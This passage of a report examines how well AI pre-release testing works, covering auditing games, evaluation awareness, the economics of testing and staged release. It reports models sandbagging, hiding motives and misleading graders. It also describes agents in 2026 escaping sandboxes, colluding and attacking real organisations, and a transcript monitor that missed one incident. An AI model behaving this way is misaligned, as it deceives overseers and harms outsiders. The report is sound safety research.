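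Early versions also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompts. This led researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

In both cases the strange behaviour was noticed first, and the internal tools then helped explain it. That helps developers repair a model, but it is weak evidence that an audit would catch a model whose behaviour looks normal. An episode with Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to showing that. The model used a programming shortcut that its instructions forbade, and added a line to its code saying it had not. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the work, though it wrote nothing about this.

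### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an early game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to do whatever it believed its training would reward, including things users would not want, and to conceal this motive. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

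Interpretability alone does not explain that result. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) reports that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the model's training data, which contained documents describing the flaw. In the paper's own test, an AI auditor examined a similar model without access to the training data. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had written descriptions of the model's activations, and in less than 3% without them, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

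Internal access made a large difference, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The auditor's success depended on reading the right layer. Descriptions of a later layer revealed some of the model's individual habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor who does not yet know the flaw has no sure way to choose the right layer.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The attacking team supplied five models. Two were sandbaggers that imitated a weaker model on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using probes. A probe is a simple formula that scores a model's activations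 for one property, here deception.

The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. The only model they judged fit for release was a sandbagger. They flagged all three harmless models, including a copy of their own trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing.

The probes gave high deception scores across many tests to the sandbagging model that the auditors wanted to release, even though its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, with some reason. Double negatives also raised the scores, and the attacking team had trained a harmless model to use double negatives so that it would raise false alarms. The probes failed altogether on the other sandbagging model.

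In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could retrain the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question brought out its full ability on that test. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but the same training also improved some harmless models. The auditors finished with two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities, since removing it proved easier than detecting it.

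In the end, the auditors flagged one of the two sandbaggers and two of the three harmless models. An audit with those error rates would be useless to the developer in the running example, who needs a flag to be about three times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. But five models are far too few to estimate the rates, and a developer's ordinary safe models would not have habits designed to fool an auditor. In an easier trial game, before the attackers used these tricks, the auditors flagged none of the three harmless models.

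Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could run many more games. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit these flaws. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

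The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the target model's internals. It had a helper model write varied fragments of text for the target model to continue. Tools that used internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models more strongly trained not to confess.

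The internal tools could also mislead the agent. In one setup, researchers steered the target model towards honesty, and it often reported faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

This result seriously weakens the hope that internal tools would be stronger in general. It matters less for the argument from information, because in scenarios designed to bring out its flaw, every one of these models showed it more strongly than the original model did. A well-aimed behavioural test could reveal such flaws. An audit would add most for a model whose behaviour shows no sign of a flaw. The best example in these games is the sandbagger with clean transcripts and high deception scores, but it is only one model.

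### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. The UK institute found that Opus 4.6 less often mentioned being tested than Opus 4.5 did, but was better at telling tests from real use when asked. Auditors can instead look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test.

Anthropic used written descriptions of a model's activations to check whether the model was aware of being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while coding, the descriptions indicated this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

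The measure fell, as it should, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model away from the idea of a test, and it usually fell when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic. But it can miss obvious awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's written reasoning did. The researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response, so they probably missed the relevant passages.

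Anthropic suppresses a model's internal representation of being tested and reruns the same tests to find out whether awareness of testing changes the model's behavior. This concern became pressing with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, when a comparison of features at different stages of training showed a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built four directions from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. It subtracted each direction in turn, and also subtracted directions with no relevant meaning to check whether any interference would make the model misbehave.

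Suppressing the direction that contrasts a test with a conversation moderately increased misbehaviour in the automated audit. The model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it. Suppressing the other directions had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Scores on a biology test did not change, so Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging there.

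The increase suggests that ordinary tests understate how readily the model would help someone do harm. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that the model may detect misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, the same process would also protect real users, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is.

The near-zero results are encouraging, but they do not establish that the model would behave well if it were sure a situation was real. In the blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning that it might be in a test, but the descriptions of its activations still indicated awareness fairly often. Anthropic could not suppress the idea further because stronger steering began to garble the model's output.

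In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau studied the same question in six openly available models in August 2026. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts and checked how well it told test questions from real users' messages. Given a random test question and a random user message, the probe at its best layer would rank the two correctly at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But its score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than they could get from random directions.

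When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the idea of a test, the models mentioned tests more often. Steering the other way did not consistently reduce these mentions, which were already very rare. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes, but a model that writes less about tests may still recognise them, and its behaviour may or may not change. Using stated awareness to check an internal measure is also risky, because the two can disagree on almost every prompt.

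### Why a clean audit may mean little

The tools capture only part of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's descriptions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations they covered, and each version of the tool read only one layer. A dangerous plan might make up only a tiny share of that variation, so auditors could miss it even if the percentage were much higher.

The descriptions also contain invented details. One included a quote about a white jacket that was not in the text the model had read. Auditors can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

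Asking the same question repeatedly can also make activation oracles more reliable, but it means discarding answers that don't agree often enough. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for a secret word ten times in each case and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. The figures below convert their percentages into results per 1,000 cases.

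| Rule | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a single answer | 466 | 534 | 0 |
| Require eight of ten to agree | 183 | 11 | 806 |

The stricter rule removes nearly all the wrong answers, but also about six in ten of the right ones. A developer whose models are mostly safe might accept that, since false alarms would otherwise outnumber the real ones. The rule would be less useful to a developer who needs evidence of safety before releasing a model, because the usual result is "no answer".

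Some apparent successes of interpretability audits may not involve the model's internal reasoning at all. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes how an oracle can reconstruct the text near an activation and answer from that text. An auditor could learn as much by reading the transcript. Such an audit would tend to miss whatever behavioural tests miss, so it would lose the independence from those tests that made it worth doing.

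Methods that find planted flaws may not find flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that adding a narrow flaw to a finished model changes a small and fairly readable part of it, whereas a flaw that develops during the main training might be more diffuse. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on versions of the models that did not yet contain the secret, but a developer whose model acquired a flaw early in training may have no clean version to use. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform by reflex, while a real sandbagger might have to reason about when to underperform and so leave more traces.

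Training can also weaken the signal auditors rely on. Taylor and colleagues did not let the attacking team train its models against internal detectors, because earlier research had shown that such training can hide what the detectors look for. The probes' partial success therefore applies only to a developer that keeps its internal tools out of training, and even that may not be enough. In Sheshadri and colleagues' games, the training against confession penalised only what models wrote, yet internal tools did worse on the models given the stronger version of this training.

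### The missing error rates

To calculate the expected value of sample information (EVSI) of an audit, a developer would need to know how often the audit catches dangerous models that have already passed the behavioural tests, and how often it misses the same models as the developer's other tests. Auditing games mostly measure how often auditors find a flaw in models that haven't been screened with behavioural tests, which is an easier task.

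The false-alarm rate is even less certain. All 56 models in AuditBench have a flaw, and the agent had to make ten guesses about each, so the results do not measure how often it would flag a safe model. The sandbagging game included harmless models, but Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models (ten across both games) and auditors (one team) to estimate error rates.

Auditors could get better figures for the false-alarm rate by examining safe models. If they examined 23 without a false alarm, then by the 3/n rule they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 13%, the limit for the 40%-sensitive audit in the running example. These models would have to resemble the one awaiting release, and someone would have to be confident that they were safe. Sheshadri and colleagues note that even their original model had quirks, so an auditor who flagged it might be right.

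The rate also depends on the threshold the auditors choose. Bauer and colleagues found that one oracle did no better than chance at detecting flattery when they relied on its yes-or-no answers, because it nearly always answered "no". Its underlying scores separated flattering cases from the rest fairly well, so a different threshold would have given a useful test. An audit like the one of Opus 4.6 has no single threshold to report, because experts decided which signals to pursue and when an innocent explanation was good enough, as they did with the calculation tool. Nobody has measured how often such judgements are wrong.

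## What testing costs, including accidents

The running example has so far used invented prices for tests, such as $40m a copy. Published figures suggest direct costs are much lower, perhaps a few million dollars for a thorough set of tests, while the example's single test is worth $350m. The costs that could change the decision are harder to price, because they arise when a test harms outsiders or misleads the people who rely on it.

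### What a test costs to run

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly the length of a short word. Some evaluations of frontier models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A single run can still be cheap. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of AISI's work on hacking tests, reports that a 50-million-token run costs about $10 on average and $60 at most. Costs rise when testers repeat many tasks or use models to analyse the results. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

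Expert time adds to the cost and limits how much testers can cover. In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checks and reporting. Tests that staff adapt to the model take one to two weeks. Full red teaming by experts, sometimes with human trials, can take several weeks. Worrying results at one tier lead to testing at the next. This saves money, but the experts may never look for a danger that the automated tests missed.

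One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 took 80 hours of biologists' time, or $24,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. This suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the microbiologists lacked, though five teams are too few to measure the effect well.

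Hacking tests may also need software flaws that nobody has published, since a model could look up a known one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said his firm would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

Suppose a developer pays for 1,000 runs at $60 each, 20 unpublished flaws at $100,000 each and 5,000 hours of expert time at $300 an hour. The total is about $3.6m. The quantities are assumptions, and the total leaves out the cost of the staff who build and maintain the tests, but costs would have to be nearly 100 times as high to equal the value of the test in the running example.

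### Who pays, and how long they get

An outside tester pays for staff and computing power but receives almost none of that $350m. A cost that is trivial for a developer can therefore stop an outsider from running a test. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one access point with other testers and soon reach its usage limits, so they cannot run large tests before release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed these problems on companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side".

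METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. Outside assessors who rely on a developer's data can catch mistakes in its reasoning, but any errors in the data will carry over into their assessment.

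Developers have some choice over testers' usage limits. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave METR unusually high limits, which allowed three investigators to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts quickly. In the running example, each percentage point of sensitivity is worth $5m, so a developer should allow another week of testing if it would add even one point for less than that, including the cost of delaying the launch.

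### Why a capped budget understates a model

An agent works on a hard task by trying something, reading the result and trying again. Testers usually limit how many tokens or steps it can use, and a run that reaches the limit counts as a failure even if the next attempt would have worked. An attacker could let the model continue.

AISI and Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, gave models much larger budgets than usual to see how much budget size matters. AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular 1,000 steps. Older models soon stopped improving, while those released since November 2025 kept solving more tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's harder tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

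*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and also found that fixed token budgets can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. A small budget can therefore hide how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are now. AISI measures progress by the length of task that models can complete. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, that length doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days with smaller budgets. A developer who relied on the smaller budgets would expect a dangerous ability to arrive later than it would.

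Larger budgets do not always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending raised success on a set of offensive hacking tasks but did not meaningfully improve it on a defensive set. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget hardly helped a model that regularly ran out of tokens. Testers can check whether a larger budget would help by rerunning part of a test with a far higher limit.

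The check is cheap compared with the possible loss. A limit that saves $50 a run saves $50,000 over 1,000 runs, but if it also lowers the test's sensitivity by one point, it costs the developer in the running example $5m. AISI has looked for savings in a different way, by stopping a test once its result is precise enough.

### Accidents in 2026

Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real organisations or people during hacking tests.

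The largest accident was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI ran the models in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet, but in July they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

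Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that the test could continue. A week later, agents overloaded an internal service and made it unavailable. OpenAI tightened its controls and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

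OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Irregular had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left them connected to the internet, although Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no access. Each incident harmed a different organisation:

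- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
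- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. The first search also missed some transcripts. When Anthropic checked them in August, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems that January.

AISI gave the models it was testing internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do with them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the security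 alert and found no resulting harm.

Agents overstepped in 8% of AISI's runs, a figure that counts attempts in one difficult exercise. In Anthropic's first review, which counted successful break-ins across many kinds of test, agents broke into a real system in about one run in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, and neither is the chance of an accident in a typical test.

The accidents also took a lot of time and work to deal with. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. It later searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents.

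### What accidents do to the value of a test

In the running example, how much an accident reduces the value of a test depends heavily on what the developer would do without the test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing its full $50bn loss during testing. The value of the test falls only from $350m to $310m, because the developer would have released that model without the test.

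A developer that would otherwise keep the model locked away has much more to lose from an accident during testing. When the loss from a dangerous model was $10 trillion, four independent tests were worth $646m, but they are worth nothing if a dangerous model has at least a 1 in 155 chance of doing its full damage during the tests. Developers therefore need better isolation before testing starts when the possible loss is larger.

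The accidents of 2026 caused nothing like such losses, but they show that testing can harm people who had no say in it. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such accidents.

### What the accidents revealed

The accidents also produced evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created. It kept the higher estimate in its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one. Anthropic still released the new model, and the incidents affected how it tests and trains its models more than they affected that decision.

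Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

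It then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so how they would behave in a real one is uncertain.

This evidence is valuable because ordinary tests had not produced it. But it is a poor argument for tolerating accidents, since Anthropic could have run a simulation like this beforehand without harming anyone. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

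### False assurance

Before the incidents, Anthropic's audits had found no sign of misalignment this severe. Missing a problem like this is harmful when a developer drops a safeguard because an audit found no problems.

If the developer in the running example can add safeguards, releasing every model with them is worth $841m per model. If the test has 80% sensitivity, lifting the safeguards from models that pass raises this to $845m. If the true sensitivity is only 40%, the same policy is worth $665m, which is $176m less than keeping the safeguards on every model. Lifting them is worth more only if sensitivity is above about 79%, and nobody can measure sensitivity that precisely.

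Testers can limit this problem by stating what their results do not support. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. METR said that its work on Mythos 5.1 was not meant to verify claims about compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. Developers can also stop using misleading tests. Anthropic plans to drop one that asks models to design viral DNA that evades suppliers' screening, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

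### The spread of dangerous knowledge

To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers first have to work out how someone might do it. AISI says that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about who might cause harm and how. The test questions, successful answers and versions of the model without safeguards all need protection, and each additional tester is another possible source of a leak.

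Unpublished software flaws raise a similar problem. A tester who buys one and keeps it secret to keep the test useful leaves users exposed until somebody else finds and fixes it. Reporting the flaw protects users but may make the test less useful.

Testers can make a test safer by replacing the dangerous task with a harmless one. For example, Anthropic's biologists planned how to protect a crop from a disease instead of how to create a disease. But testers then have to show that success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one.

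### How far isolation and earlier testing help

All three organisations have tightened their controls. Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut off the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision. They should also check that each task has a solution, since impossible or misconfigured tasks played a part in OpenAI's and AISI's accidents as well. Instructions should forbid internet access, not just state that there is none, and a monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do.

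Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if its partner's environments had been isolated as intended. This is plausible, because its models got out through an open connection. But isolation offers less reassurance about OpenAI's models, which broke out of a closed environment. Monitoring also has gaps. In Anthropic's trials, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but another kind, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real.

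Isolation can also make a hacking test less realistic. If cutting off the internet lowers sensitivity by five points, the test in the running example loses $25m of its value. Good security is expensive too. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a wider effort that began in April 2026, before the company knew of the incidents. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, three months of their time would cost about $19m, several times the direct cost of the tests priced above.

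Testing earlier can reveal harmful behavior before a model is capable enough to do serious damage. At OpenAI, agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, two months before the attack. An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month, and acting on it then might have prevented the break-in. But some agents had already reached the internet during that training, so tests at that stage need the same isolation as tests before release.

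## What can be learned after release instead

The test in the running example is worth $350m compared with releasing the model to everyone and never learning whether it is dangerous. But most developers watch how people use a model after release and can withdraw it if it causes harm. A developer therefore needs to know how much a test adds to what the developer would learn later anyway.

### Keeping a choice open

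Economists first studied this problem for decisions that harm the environment permanently. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced what is now called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It arises only when the future is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

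*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains the concept with a choice over two periods. Suppose that building on a piece of land earns $10m this year. In later years the project will either earn $60m or lose $40m, with equal probability, and nobody can undo it. Building now is worth $10m + $30m − $20m = $20m. An owner who waits a year without learning anything gives up the first $10m, so waiting is worth $10m. But if the owner will know by next year which outcome will occur, waiting is worth $30m, because the owner builds only in the good case. The quasi-option value is $20m, the difference between waiting with and without that knowledge.

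An owner who forgot about learning would build now, even though waiting is better. If the first year's earnings were $25m instead of $10m, building now would be worth $35m and would be the right choice, although the quasi-option value would still be $20m. Fisher and Hanemann also warn against treating this value as an extra benefit, because an analyst who has already allowed for later learning would count it twice.

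The example assumes that the owner can learn without building. But an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and it strengthens the case for some development. The right amount depends on how quickly the information comes, since a company that can learn everything from one well doesn't need to drill ten.

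### A release to 1% of users

Staged release works like the exploratory well. A developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access as evidence comes in. Suppose the developer in the running example starts with 1% of users, and a dangerous model does harm in proportion to its use. The expected harm from this first stage is 1% × 1% × $50bn, or $5m.

Suppose also that watching these users is as good at revealing danger as the test, and that the two make unrelated errors. Staged release without a test is then worth about $837m per model, almost as much as the $840.5m from testing first and then releasing to everyone.

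A test before the first stage now serves as a second copy. It adds about $33m by improving the decision on wider release, and about $3.5m by keeping flagged models away from the first users. The total is about $36m, roughly a tenth of the original $350m. The test is therefore not worth buying at the earlier price of $40m a copy, but one that costs a few million dollars still is.

This result depends heavily on the harm being small in the first stage.

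| Share of the full loss that a dangerous model causes in the first stage | Value of testing first |
|---|---|
| 1% | $36m |
| 10% | $65m |
| 50% | $200m |
| 100% | $350m |

In the last row, a single early use can cause the whole loss. By the time the developer learns that the model is dangerous, the loss has already happened, so the test is worth as much as it was without staged release.

### Harm that gives no warning

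A developer can also learn almost nothing from a first stage that passes without harm. Suppose that a dangerous model does harm only if one particular person uses it to cause a disaster. That person has a 1% chance of being among the first users, so the expected early harm is still $5m. But because the disaster is the only sign of danger, a first stage without one lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 1% to 0.99%, and the test is still worth about $350m.

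*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) identifies this as a general problem with rare, extreme harms, such as a pandemic started with new biotechnology. As time passes without a disaster, a company becomes slightly more optimistic and keeps going, even when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. The paper recommends letting companies experiment freely up to a fixed limit.

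Less extreme harm can go unnoticed too, as some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models did. But real use includes situations no tester thought of, and it can expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Watching early users is therefore probably better than testing at revealing common, visible faults, and worse at revealing rare or hidden ones.

### How fast economists would adopt a risky technology

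Economists have asked the same question about whole economies, and their answers depend on how people learn about harm and whether they can reverse course.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, a new technology makes every industry grow faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries that use the technology cannot give it up. While no disaster happens, the estimated chance μ that one will ever come falls at the rate

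dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one. An industry should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

The best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In the paper's numerical example, the probability μ that the technology is disaster-prone starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive if it is, and half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The better technology should be adopted more slowly in this example because it does more damage when misused, and because faster growth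 makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters less.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use a technology. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Suppose the harm would be ten times the benefit and both periods count equally. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If adoption is reversible and full adoption reveals after one period whether the technology is harmful, the threshold rises to about 18%. It rises because society can keep a safe technology and drop a harmful one.

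When adoption is irreversible, Gans's answer depends on what society would do if it could not learn from adopting the technology. A society that would adopt it anyway should start more slowly, while one that would otherwise reject it may do better to adopt a little to learn about it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and assumes that nobody can undo adoption. It also assumes that the company knows more than the regulator and is keener to expand, for instance because it does not bear all the harm. Under these assumptions, the rule with the best worst-case result is a limit on how far the company can expand in each period, which the regulator sets using what it has learned so far. Below the limit, the company pays no penalty and can go as slowly as it likes, because the regulator has no reason to hurry a company that chooses to go slowly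 despite being too keen to expand.

| Study | How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Not always | Start slowly, then speed up |
| Gans | By using the technology | Yes | Adopt fully, unless harm is too likely |
| Gans | By using the technology | No | Start cautiously, sometimes with a little use just to learn |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both ways | No | Limit expansion in each period |

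Testing before release is like learning by waiting, except that it takes work as well as time. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it works best when the product behaves the same way in the laboratory and in the world. He is less confident that it can reveal effects that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation once AI can do their assignments. His case for early use is strong for a hosted model whose harms are visible and reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman advise waiting, and their assumptions fit better when a model could help start a pandemic.

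None of these models shows how fast a particular company should release a particular AI model. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the numbers in their model are hugely uncertain, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

### Staged release in practice

Anthropic, for example, released its Mythos-class models in stages. Selected organisations got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the public got Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic had refused to release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities.

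The two months between these releases gave the selected organisations time to fix their software and gave Anthropic time to build its safeguards. They were less useful for learning how the public might misuse the model, because companies chosen to defend software are among the least likely to attack it. Starting with trusted users rather than random ones is safer, but for the same reason it reveals less about misuse. Red teaming the safeguards before the public release was therefore still valuable.

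In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Staging access this way keeps most of the benefit of a wide release, as long as the limits hold.

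Staged release also gives some companies an advantage over others. Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access. The running example leaves out the disadvantage to a company that waits two months for a tool its competitors already have.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot limit the model to 1% of users, because anyone who downloads the weights can copy them. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that such a developer can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open weights see this as their main strength, because no single company can control who uses the model or how. Critics of tighter scrutiny add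 that it could entrench the largest companies.

Both sides agree that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which makes testing beforehand more valuable. In the running example, the test is worth the full $350m to a developer that publishes the weights at once. The developer could rely less on the test by first offering the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model, and publishing the weights later. But this stage would not show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so testers would still have to remove them and see.

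### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that postpones release may still use the model itself. Anthropic's "Model 2" appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and in August 2026 the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff still used it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model's risks than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in ability.

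*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that the strongest internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and their claims are hard to check, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that unreleased models can harm outsiders.

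Internal use can bring large benefits without a release. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Keeping a model internal also keeps outside criminals from using it, but it does not stop theft or harm that the model causes on its own. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

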